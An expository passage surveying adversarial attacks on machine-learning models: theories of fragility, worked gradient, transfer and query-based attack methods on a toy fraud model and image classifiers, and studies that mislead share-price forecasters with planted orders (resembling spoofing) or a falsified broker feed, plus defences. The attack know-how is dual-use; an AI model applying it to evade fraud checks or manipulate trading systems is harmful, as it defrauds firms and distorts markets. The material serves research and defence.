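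*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that a common type of image network has adversarial examples even when its weights are random, so training on fragile patterns cannot fully explain them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, concludes that geometry alone is probably not enough to explain practical attacks either.

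### Too few examples or too few parameters

A model might also be fragile because it was trained on too little data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies an artificial problem in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre, with random noise in every feature. With the settings chosen, a single training example is enough for good ordinary accuracy. Good accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack requires significantly more examples, and according to *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), the number grows at least with the square root of the number of features.

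When a linear model learns its weights from one example, they are mostly noise. The model is still accurate on a typical input because the effects of the wrong weights cancel. But an attacker can change every input feature slightly, choosing each change so that these effects add up instead. Training on more examples averages the noise out of the weights.

The spheres give some support to this. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose form suited the task. With a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were wrong and it had adversarial examples. With 50 million examples, it learned a perfect solution. The more general network also trained on 50 million examples but still made errors, so the amount of data was not all that mattered.

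Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, point to the size of the model instead. A model with about as many parameters as training examples can usually fit them all. They proved that fitting them *smoothly*, so that small input changes have small effects, takes about *d* times as many parameters, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states the result as a lower bound on the model's Lipschitz constant, the steepest ratio of output change to input change. For a model with *p* parameters that fits *N* noisy examples, the bound is on the order of √(*Nd*/*p*). With 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, the bound is about ten times as high for a model with 10,000 parameters as for one with a million.

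The proof assumes that the data is spread out in roughly the way the sphere results require. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* shows that without this assumption, a number of parameters proportional to the number of examples may be enough for a smooth model. A large model can be smooth, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will make it so.

### Features that share directions inside a network

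A network often has to keep track of more features than it has internal dimensions. It can do this by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. If feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ* (of length 1), the network's reading of feature *j* is

*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* (*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*), summed over all other features *i*

This sum is interference, and it normally stays small because few features are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many features in the combination that makes the interference add up. This is the same linear argument, applied inside the network.

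Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, where a network represents more features than it has internal units, may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They had small networks represent 100 features with 20 units and found that those with more superposition were more vulnerable to attacks. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition. They could not control superposition directly in a full-size image network, so they could only show that robust versions scored lower on an indirect measure of it.

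*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more strictly by calculating in advance which perturbation should work best. In small artificial networks, the perturbations an attack program found closely matched the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match, and random directions scored 0). When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The rate at which attacks carried over to a second network also fitted the theory. It was 5% when the data left the arrangement of features to chance, and 98% when correlations in the data forced both networks into the same arrangement.

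The predicted and observed attack patterns match less closely in image classifiers that have more dimensions for their classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the network had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, which seems right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that having a formula for an attack does not show that superposition is its source. Fragile features may partly explain the link between superposition and vulnerability. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that robust training makes a network drop these features, which leaves fewer to fit into the same dimensions.

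### What carries over to financial models

All of this evidence comes from images and artificial data. Some financial models use fewer than 20 features, while even a small photograph has thousands of pixel values, so the arguments that depend on a large number of input features need checking first.

The table applies the linear argument to models of three sizes. It assumes independent features with equal weights, chosen so that the score's day-to-day variation is the same in all three models. Each model starts from a score of 0.5.

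| Features | Size of each weight | Score after harmful changes of 0.02 | Typical shift from random changes of 0.02 | Change per feature that flips the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.03 | just over 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.03 | just over 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | −0.50 | 0.03 | just over 0.01 |

A model with 20 features needs a larger change to each feature than one with 1,000, but that change, 0.07 of a standard deviation, is still small. A model can also have many more inputs than features. A forecasting model that reads 20 features for each of the last 60 days has 1,200 inputs, although values on neighbouring days often move together, which limits how freely an attacker can change them.

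Fragile features probably matter more in price forecasting than in vision. A feature whose correlation with tomorrow's direction is 0.05 would, used alone, predict that direction correctly about 52% of the time, which is respectable for this kind of forecast. By Ilyas and colleagues' definition, its usefulness is 0.05, and an attacker who can shift it by *ε* standard deviations reduces that to 0.05 − *ε*. If *ε* is above 0.05, the usefulness becomes negative and the feature misleads the model on average. Weak signals are therefore fragile almost by definition, whether or not a person could notice the change.

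The geometric argument applies least well to price prediction. On the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues' search found no errors below 100 dimensions, though they note that it could have missed some. Their theorem also concerns rare errors in a task where every point has a definite right answer. A price model that is wrong on a third or more of days would have many errors a small input change away even without the geometric effect.

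Data shortage is a serious problem in finance, since ten years of daily prices give only about 2,500 examples. Robustness may require less extra data when there are few features, because the requirement grows with the square root of the number of features. Going from 20 features to 1,000 multiplies it by about seven. By Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, a smooth fit to 2,500 days and 20 features would take around 50,000 parameters, which is a small network by current standards. The theorem covers only models that fit the noise in their training data, and fitting noise is a more serious problem for a forecaster than being attacked.

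Superposition should matter little in a network with 20 inputs and plenty of internal dimensions, but it could matter a lot in a language model that reads financial news. Stevinson and colleagues cite Llama 3 8B, which chooses among more than 128,000 word pieces using 4,096 internal dimensions.

### Does a weak signal leave most inputs near the boundary?

Financial predictions may be especially easy to change because markets are hard to predict. A sensible model's probabilities stay close to one half, so a small change to the input should be enough to reverse the prediction. This is an inference, as none of the works above tests it on financial data.

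A probability of 51% does not show that the input is close to the decision boundary. Dividing every weight and the constant in the forecaster by ten shrinks every score to a tenth of its size, which brings the probabilities closer to 50%. But each change to an input also moves the score only a tenth as far, so flipping a forecast takes the same perturbation as before.

A better explanation is based on whether there is a gap between the classes. In an easy task, such as telling 3s from 7s, the scores form two separate groups with few inputs in between. When the signal is very weak, the scores for rises and falls overlap almost completely and form a single hump around zero. Suppose a linear model has 20 independent, equally weighted features, and an attacker can change each by at most 0.2. If the scores follow a normal curve centred on zero, the attacker could flip about 63% of forecasts. If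 the two classes were instead centred three standard deviations either side of the boundary, the attacker could flip about 2%.

One piece of indirect evidence suggests that many inputs lie close to the boundary. In the share-price experiments by Nehemya and colleagues, random noise flipped about one forecast in six. But a very steep model would produce the same result. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the smallest change that flips each forecast, and comparing models of the same design on prices that are easier and harder to predict.

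## How does an attacker find a change that works?

An attacker who uses evasion looks for the change to the input that makes the model's loss as large as possible within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the problem as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct answer. For a simple formula, an attacker can solve this exactly. For a deep network, nobody can usually be sure of having found the worst δ, so a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor.

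### One step along the gradient

Take a small model that scores card payments for fraud. Its three features, on a common scale, are the size of the payment, the age of the account and the number of recent payments. The weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the constant is −0.4 (these numbers are invented too). A fraudulent payment with features (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) gets the score

z = 2(0.3) − 1(0.2) + 0.5(0.4) − 0.4 = 0.2

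which is a 55% probability of fraud, so the model flags it. The gradient of the loss is (−0.90, +0.45, −0.23). A smaller payment, an older account or fewer recent payments would each increase the model's error.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the signs of those three numbers:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Every feature moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The sizes of the slopes don't matter because the cap applies to each feature separately, and an attacker who leaves any feature short of its cap wastes part of the budget. With ε = 0.1 the input becomes (0.2, 0.3, 0.3), and the score is

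z = 2(0.2) − 1(0.3) + 0.5(0.3) − 0.4 = −0.15

The probability drops to 46% and the payment goes through. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the method is exact for a logistic model like this one, so no other change within the cap does more damage. For a neural network it is only approximate, because the slope may vary within the cap. Its main advantage is that it needs only one gradient calculation.

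### Many small steps

Suppose a model's score is the product of two features, *a* × *b*, and the attacker wants to push it below zero. The features start at 0.10 and 0.05, and each can move by up to 0.2. Both slopes are positive at the start, so the one-step method lowers both features by 0.2. Both are now negative, their product is still positive, and the attack has failed. An attacker who takes steps of 0.08 and recalculates the gradient each time succeeds:

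| | *a* | *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| One step of 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.015 |
| First step of 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.0006 |
| Second step of 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.011 |
| Third step of 0.08 | 0.18 | −0.15 | −0.027 |

The third step would have taken *b* to −0.19, which is outside the budget, so the attacker moves it back to the limit of −0.15. That correction is called projection. The whole method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

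xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget.

Mądry and colleagues measured how much more effective the extra steps make an attack, using a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, accuracy fell to 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven smaller steps and 45.8% after twenty. A developer who tested this network only with the one-step attack would have overstated its accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points.

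PGD can still get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though another point within the budget has a higher loss. Attackers therefore run it from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of five pictures and found that the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that no method relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Restarts made some difference in their tests on handwritten digits, where a robust network's accuracy fell from 91.8% after 100 steps from one start to 89.3% with 20 starts.

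### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the budget and maximises the damage. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the damage and minimise the change, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. Their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

where g is zero or less exactly when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the input towards the wrong answer. The constant c sets the balance between them.

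In the fraud model, g can be the score when it is positive and zero otherwise. With c = 0.05, the search stops at a score of 0.07, so the model still flags the payment. The search reaches the boundary once c is about 0.076, with the change (−0.076, +0.038, −0.019). This change moves each feature in proportion to its weight and has a Euclidean length of 0.087, about half that of the one-step change above. For a network, nobody knows the right c in advance. Carlini and Wagner found it by repeated halving, trying 20 values of c with up to 10,000 steps for each.

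They also tried seven versions of g, and the worst needed changes about three times as large as the best. Versions based on the model's probabilities tended to do badly because a confident model's probabilities hardly respond to small changes. For one of them, the average slope was about one in a million at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. They chose a version that uses the raw class scores, before the network converts them into probabilities.

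The table compares the three methods on an ImageNet classifier, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The size of a change is the largest amount by which it alters any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average over successful attacks. The one-step and repeated attacks had no fixed budget.

| Method | Any wrong answer | A wrong answer chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
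| One step | 100% success, size 0.004 | 2% success, size 0.064 |
| Repeated steps | 100% success, size 0.004 | 99% success, size 0.01 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% success, size 0.004 | 100% success, size 0.006 |

The simplest method worked as well as the others when the attacker could accept any error, but it was nearly useless when the attacker needed a specific error. Attacking a model that predicts only "rise" or "fall" is closer to the first case.

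Carlini and Wagner also built a version that changes as few pixels as possible. It starts by allowing changes to every pixel, then rules out the least useful ones one at a time until the attack stops working. Changing an average of 48 pixels out of about 89,000 was enough to cause some error. This version most closely resembles an attack by someone who controls only a few of a financial model's inputs.

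The smallest-change attack was about ten times slower than repeated gradient steps, but no search took longer than a few minutes per image. Researchers still use it for much the same purpose. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) says that it needs more computation than the one-step method but is generally more powerful and often the stronger benchmark for testing defences. All these methods now have many variants. *A decade of adversarial examples* (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025) reports that a 2018 survey listed 12 attacks on image models and a 2022 survey listed more than 50. It also describes a recent trend of training a second neural network to generate the perturbations.

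### One change for many inputs

The methods described so far require the exact input before the search starts. Someone who wants to distort tomorrow's price forecast doesn't have tomorrow's prices, so Nehemya and colleagues used a universal perturbation against their share-price models.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defines a universal perturbation as a single vector v, within the budget, that changes the model's answer for most inputs when added to them. The paper's algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images. Whenever v does not yet change the model's answer for an image, the algorithm finds the smallest addition to v that would, adds it, and projects v back into the budget. It repeats passes through the sample until v changes the answer for a large enough share of the images.

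Each universal perturbation was built from 10,000 images and tested on 50,000 others. With no colour value changing by more than 10 levels, the perturbations flipped between 77.8% and 93.7% of the answers on six networks. In a separate comparison that limited Euclidean length instead, a universal perturbation flipped 85% of one network's answers, while random vectors of the same length flipped 10%. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still flipped over 30% of the answers on new images.

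In a linear model, one change can work on many inputs because it shifts every score by the same amount. In the fraud model, the change (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) lowers every payment's score by 0.35. This gets every flagged payment with a score below 0.35 past the model and doesn't change the answer for the rest.

A network's decision boundary curves, so the best direction varies from input to input, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the directions overlap heavily. They calculated the smallest successful perturbation for many images and extracted the 100 directions that best summarised them. A random vector built from those directions changed the network's answer on 38% of other images, nearly four times as many as an ordinary random vector did.

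### Training a stand-in for a hidden model

All of this requires the model's gradient. An outsider normally can't calculate it, but can attack a surrogate instead.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tested this on a digit classifier that an online service, MetaMind, had trained for them. They could see only the label it gave each image. They wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the classifier label them, and trained a surrogate on the results. To learn where the classifier's boundary lay, they then made a copy of each image, shifted slightly in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest, and had the classifier label the copies. Each round doubled the number of images, giving them 6,400 after six rounds.

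The surrogate classified only 67% of real test digits correctly. Even so, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples that Papernot and colleagues made with the surrogate, compared with about 5% of unaltered digits. The misclassification rate was slightly higher, at 84.24%, for examples made with a surrogate that started from 150 standard test digits. The changes could be large, up to 30% of each pixel's full range.

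*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) improved the procedure so that it took only 800 queries to reach misclassification rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. The paper also showed that attacks transfer between types of model, including decision trees, which many lenders and fraud teams use.

### Why attacks transfer, and when they don't

A surrogate can differ from the target's parameters as long as it gets most of the directions right. Suppose an attacker's surrogate for the fraud model has weights (1, −1, 1). All three signs are correct, so the one-step method produces the same perturbation as before. If the surrogate has the wrong sign for the third weight, the attack moves that feature the wrong way, but the target's score still falls by 0.25, which is enough to flip the answer. If only the second sign is wrong, the score falls by 0.15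 and the model still flags the payment.

A perturbation computed on a surrogate model transfers to the target if it points in roughly the direction of the target's own gradient and is large enough. Models trained for the same task often have similar gradients because they learn similar patterns. NIST (2025) cites work finding that transfer also depends on how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the surrogate is.

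The surrogate's design can greatly affect how often an attack transfers to the target. Papernot and colleagues describe the effect as limited, but in their comparison the transfer rate was 75.74% when the surrogate had the same design as the target and as low as 43.48% when it didn't. Universal perturbations are also less effective on networks they weren't built for. Those that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built for one network changed between 39% and 74% of answers on the others.

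Differences in training can stop transfer almost completely. The robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 50.0% of pictures correctly when a seven-step attack used its own gradient. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attack came from a separately trained copy given the same robust training, and 86.0% when it came from a copy with ordinary training, barely below the 87.3% on unaltered pictures. The ordinary and robust networks had the same design and task, but they had learned to rely on different patterns.

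The smallest perturbations mostly exploit quirks of a single network, so an attacker who develops a perturbation on one network and relies on it transferring to another needs a larger one than an attacker who can see the target. Experiments by Stevinson and colleagues in 2025 and Crawford and colleagues in 2026 fit this account.

The smallest-change method is a poor choice for the same reason. It stops just past the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary is unlikely to be in exactly the same place. To allow for this, Carlini and Wagner added a setting that continues the search until the surrogate gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Attacks that aim for one particular wrong answer are also less likely to transfer, because both models must then give that same answer as well as be weak in the same direction.

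### Learning from the model's answers

An attacker who can submit inputs and see the results may not need a surrogate. If the model returns a probability, the attacker can change one feature slightly, see how much the probability changes, and so estimate one entry of the gradient. For the fraud model, four well-chosen queries would reveal all four unknown parameters, because the attacker can convert each probability back into a score and solve the resulting four equations.

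This becomes expensive for images. A picture of 299 × 299 pixels has about 268,000 colour values, so nudging each one separately takes at least that many queries for a single gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudged all the values at once in random directions instead. If P is the probability of the class the attacker wants, their estimate is

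gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where each of the n vectors uᵢ is a random direction and σ is a small step. Directions that raise the probability count positively, directions that lower it count negatively, and the average points roughly along the true gradient. The attacker then uses the estimate in PGD.

They tested three levels of access to an ImageNet classifier. Each attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class and could change each colour value by at most 5% of its range. The last column shows what the queries would cost at $2.40 per 1,000, the price they quote for one commercial image-checking service of the time.

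| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | about $28 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | about $119 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,500 |

Hiding the probabilities made the attack over 200 times as expensive, but it still succeeded nine times in ten.

When an attacker can see only the model's top class, small changes to the input usually don't change the output, so the attacker has no slope to measure. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues instead added random noise to an altered image many times and counted how often the model still gave the wrong answer they wanted. That share rises gradually as the image moves further into the wrong class, so an attacker can use it in place of the probability they can't see.

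*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposed a different search, called the Boundary Attack. It starts with an input that the model already gets wrong, which may be very different from the original, and takes random steps that bring the input closer to the original. It rejects any step that removes the error. The final perturbations were about as small as those from gradient-based attacks.

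Later work has mostly tried to use fewer queries. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the returned scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. This took between a third and just over half as many queries as an earlier leading method. *ADBA* (2024) reduces queries when the attacker sees only the model's final answer. It compares two directions at the same distance and, if only one fools the model, keeps that one, whereas earlier methods located the boundary precisely along each direction they considered.

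NIST, citing an earlier study, reported that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because the difficulty depends on the budget and on whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. For this reason, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey*, ask researchers to disclose their limits on queries and computation.

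For some financial models, whether an attacker can see any outputs matters more than how many queries the attack needs. A lender tells each applicant its decision, but a trading firm has no reason to show outsiders its forecasts. To attack the trading firm's model, an outsider would probably have to train a surrogate model on public prices and hope that changes that work on the surrogate also work on the firm's model.

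### Words, whole numbers and categories

A gradient describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change, but many inputs can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. Pixel values, for instance, are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner ignored this during the search and rounded the result at the end. If rounding undid the attack, they tried changing one pixel value at a time, and this always made it work again.

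Rounding is a bigger problem when there are few features and the gaps between values are wide. Suppose that adding or removing one payment changes the third feature of the fraud model by 0.25. With a cap of 0.06 on every feature, the one-step method lowers the score by 0.21, just enough to flip the answer. But the attacker can't remove a quarter of a payment, so the third feature has to stay unchanged. Changing the other two lowers the score by only 0.18, and the model still flags the payment. The attacker can't repair the change unless the cap is above 0.067.

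Categories have no natural order or distance. A model might record an applicant's occupation as a column of zeros with a single 1, and following the gradient could put 0.3 in the entry for "teacher", which matches no real occupation. An attacker can instead try the permitted values directly. Five fields with ten options each give 100,000 combinations, which a computer can check if it has its own copy of the model. With many more fields this becomes impossible, so attackers use a greedy search, which tries every change to one field (45 in the five-field example), keeps the best and repeats. This takes much less computation but can miss two changes that work only in combination.

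Decision trees pose a similar problem even with numerical inputs. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can instead use a surrogate model with a useful gradient, or one of the searches that need only the model's outputs.

An attacker who changes text has a huge number of possible edits to choose from but must keep the meaning the same. If each word in a ten-word headline has 20 possible substitutes, there are about 17 trillion versions of the headline, but a greedy search needs to test only 200 in each round. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, so an attacker with white-box access can calculate a gradient for those numbers and use it to guess which substitutes are worth testing. The attacker still has to test real words, because following the gradient rarely leads to numbers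 that match a word. The attacker also has to check that each candidate keeps the original meaning, which the gradient doesn't measure.

Projection can enforce some of the rules about which inputs are possible. NIST describes a method for network traffic and phishing pages that learns which combinations of features are possible and then projects each adversarial example back onto that set. The same method would suit price data, where a day's high can't be below its low. Each extra rule leaves the attacker fewer inputs to choose from, so an attack that ignores the rules will tend to make the model look more vulnerable than it is.

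## What happens to models that forecast from market data?

An attacker can try to mislead a price-forecasting model by placing orders, which changes the market data everyone receives, or by tampering with the data on its way to the model. Researchers have tried both on models of real share prices, and small, calculated changes flipped many of the forecasts. Most of these experiments gave the attacker information that no trader has, such as the correct answer or the next minute of prices.

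### Orders that mislead a trading model

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models that read the order book, the exchange's public list of unaccepted offers to buy or sell a share. Each line gives a price and a size (the number of shares wanted or offered at that price). The data covered the first hour of each trading day in September and October 2019 for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia on the Nasdaq exchange.

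They reduced every snapshot of the book to one number, an average of the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, weighted by size:

average = Σ (price × size) / Σ size

Each model took 6,000 inputs, one snapshot every hundredth of a second for a minute, and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next ten seconds. Goldblum and colleagues trained three types of model: a linear classifier, a multilayer network with four layers of 8,000 units, and an LSTM, a network that works through a series step by step and carries a memory forward. The models' accuracy ranged from 34% to 37%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Profitable models of this kind typically beat guessing by only a few percentage points.

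The attacker could add orders at any of the twenty prices but could not change the prices. If the book holds bids for 1,000 shares at $9.00 and offers of 1,000 shares at $9.02, the average is $9.01. Another bid for 100 shares at $9.00 lowers the average by about 0.05 cents. The extra demand lowers the average because the formula gives more weight to the lower price, which is a quirk of this input. A simulation kept each planted order in the book until a trade took place at its price. It left the other traders' orders as they were in the historical record, so nobody reacted to the attack.

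Goldblum and colleagues then followed the gradient for up to 200 steps, rounding to whole shares. They stopped when the model made an error or when filling every order would have required more than $100,000. The actual cost averaged less than $1 before fees, because few trades happen in a minute and the price rose about as often as it fell. As a control, they placed random orders worth over $2 million.

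| Share and model | Clean accuracy | Change with random orders (points) | Change with computed orders (points) | Average capital for computed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | −0.3 | −18.0 | $26,808 |
| Ford, multilayer | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | +3.3 | −5.2 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, multilayer | 35.7% | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 |
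| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 |

Results for General Electric were close to those for Ford, with losses of 15 to 27 points. The orders computed to attack the multilayer network on Ford made up only 0.4% of the shares on the order book.

The attack mostly failed on Nvidia. An Nvidia share cost about $180 at the time and a Ford share about $9, so $24,000 would buy about 2,700 Ford shares but only 133 Nvidia shares. The attacker could therefore adjust Nvidia's average only in coarse steps, and rounding to whole shares spoiled the computed attack. Nvidia also had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume, so the same number of planted shares made up more of its order book.

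The 29-point drop left the multilayer network on Ford with 7.2% accuracy, far below the 33% that guessing would give. Only an attacker who knows the right answers can push accuracy that low. The search ignored forecasts that were already wrong and flipped 80% of those that were right. If an attacker who did not know the outcomes switched every forecast at random to one of the other two answers, about half of the wrong forecasts would become right, and accuracy would fall only to about 32%.

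### Attacking without knowing the future

Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that this first attack poses no real security threat because it makes three unrealistic assumptions: the attacker knows which way the price will go, sees the whole minute of data before choosing the first order, and knows the model's parameters.

They then dropped all three. They used past data to compute one fixed sequence of orders that should push a model towards a chosen answer, and replayed it on days outside that data. They also tried each sequence on models it had not been computed for. The table gives the share of Ford forecasts that changed to the chosen answer, counting only forecasts that had been right and had not already given that answer.

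| Model under attack | Orders computed on the linear model | Orders computed on the multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Multilayer | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The planted orders made up about 1% of the book. They worked much less often than the attack that used future data, but an attacker could in principle compute them in advance. Goldblum and colleagues do not compare these rates with a matching control that used random orders, so ordinary instability may account for some of the flips.

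Of the Ford models, the LSTM was the hardest to attack using its own gradient, but orders computed on other models fooled it more easily than any of the rest. Goldblum and colleagues suspect gradient masking, where a model's gradient gives an attacker little useful guidance even though the model is no less fragile. If they are right, the LSTM's loss of only 15 points in the first experiment mostly reflects a weak search for attacks rather than a robust model.

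The computed sequences followed patterns a person can interpret. To produce a "fall" forecast, the attacker placed sell orders, then buy orders, then sell orders again, which created a dip in the average. Some attacks concentrated on the outer price levels. These resembled spoofing, the illegal practice of placing orders to fake supply or demand, even though the optimisation program had no examples of it.

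Nehemya and colleagues object that the order book can change completely before an attacker's orders arrive, and conclude that the method is limited to shares with low trading volume. Their point about the delay is fair, but their conclusion fits the results less well, since Goldblum and colleagues' attack did worst on Nvidia, which had much less volume than Ford.

### A false price feed

Nehemya and colleagues tested a universal perturbation that alters the prices a trading program receives. An attacker would either intercept the connection between the program and its broker or control the broker's systems. A corrupt or hacked broker could mislead all its customers at once. The true market price does not move, so the correct forecast stays the same.

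Nehemya and colleagues' models used 25 minutes of one-minute data on large US companies to predict whether the share price would be higher or lower five minutes later. A program first condensed the 25 minutes into 17 features. Most of these measured the return from one five-minute block's average price to the next, the spread of prices within each block, or the trend within it. To force a "rise" forecast, the researchers computed the perturbation from 120 samples taken on 2–4 January 2018, then tested it on data from the following six weeks.

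The altered prices produced a "rise" forecast more than 92% of the time on average across five well-known shares. The rate was highest in the first weeks and then gradually fell, as expected when a fixed pattern is applied to newer data. It was lowest in the fifth week, from 2 to 8 February, when the market fell sharply several times. A pattern computed in a calm market was apparently less effective at producing "rise" forecasts during a crash. The rate recovered in the sixth week.

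These rates have a baseline of about 50%, so the share of forecasts that changed is more informative. The "untargeted fooling rate" that Nehemya and colleagues report is probably this share, as the values for random noise already suggested. The values for the computed perturbation also support this reading. In all three price groups, they equal the targeted rate minus 50, to within a tenth of a point (for example, 93.93 and 43.93). The share of changed forecasts would follow this pattern if the models had originally forecast a rise for half the inputs and nearly every change was from "fall" to "rise". On this reading, the attack reversed between 79% and 88% of the original "fall" forecasts. Nehemya and colleagues define the rate as the share of inputs misclassified, which would be the same as the share changed if they had tested only inputs that the models originally got right.

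Perturbations also transferred well between their three networks. On IBM and Apple shares, a perturbation computed for one network made another give the attacker's chosen answer 93% to 95% of the time. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to the program all three networks used to turn prices into features. The networks also shared training data. Traders who download the same free software may well be in that position, but a firm that designs its own features is not, so these rates are weak evidence of how well perturbations would transfer to its model.

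### Is 0.02% a small change?

The perturbation changed prices by about 0.02%, or 3.6 cents on a $141 share. Nehemya and colleagues describe this as imperceptible, and it is tiny compared with the price. But the models use returns and trends instead of the price, and these are also tiny, so the change is larger relative to the models' inputs.

As a rough calculation, suppose a share typically moves by 1% in a trading day, which has 78 five-minute periods. If the moves are independent, a typical five-minute return is 1% / √78, or about 0.11%. Returns between five-minute averages are a little smaller, about 0.09%. An attacker who raises prices in one period by 0.02% and lowers them in the previous period by the same amount changes the return between the two averages by 0.04%, which is more than two-fifths of the typical return. For a share that moves 2% a day, the change would be about a fifth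 of the typical return.

Changes of that size would also mislead a simple model. If an attacker moves each of a linear model's 15 independent, equally weighted features by 0.4 standard deviations, the score rises by about 1.5 standard deviations. Forecasts that were evenly split before would then be 94% "rise". An attacker could not do quite this much with real prices, because raising five returns in a row by 0.04% each would take a total price change of 0.2%. Even so, the high success rate does not seem to require a weakness specific to neural networks.

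A filter that checks for unusual prices would probably miss the attack. One that checks returns would have a better chance, but it would still have to distinguish a shift of less than half a standard deviation from ordinary market noise.

### Detectors, retraining and a second broker

Nehemya and colleagues tested two defences, detection and retraining, and gave the defender a large advantage by assuming that the defender already knew the perturbation.

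Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors to recognise altered data, using datasets in which 10% of the samples contained the perturbation. One compared each sample with its nearest neighbours and failed to find the altered ones. The other, a neural network, found more of them but raised many false alarms. Both got worse as the weeks passed. The researchers suggest that to spot abnormal data, a detector has to model normal market behaviour, which is also hard for the trading program.

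Nehemya and colleagues also retrained the forecasting model on altered samples with correct labels. When these made up 40% of the retraining data, the targeted rate dropped from over 90% to around 70%, and accuracy on clean data dropped from almost 70% to a little under 60%. Guessing would give 50% on both measures, so retraining removed about half of the attack's effect and about half of the model's skill. Their conclusion that this approach is unsuitable for trading goes too far, because they retrained on one fixed perturbation, whereas adversarial training usually generates new attacks as the model changes.

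Nehemya and colleagues also suggest a simpler defence, which they did not test. A trader could buy the same data from several brokers and discard prices that do not match. This costs money, and unmanipulated feeds can also disagree because of technical faults and time differences, a serious problem for a program that trades within seconds. Regulators have more time and could compare feeds afterwards. However, comparing brokers does not protect against planted orders of the kind Goldblum and colleagues studied, because those orders really are on the exchange and every broker would report them.

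### Forecasts built on forecasts

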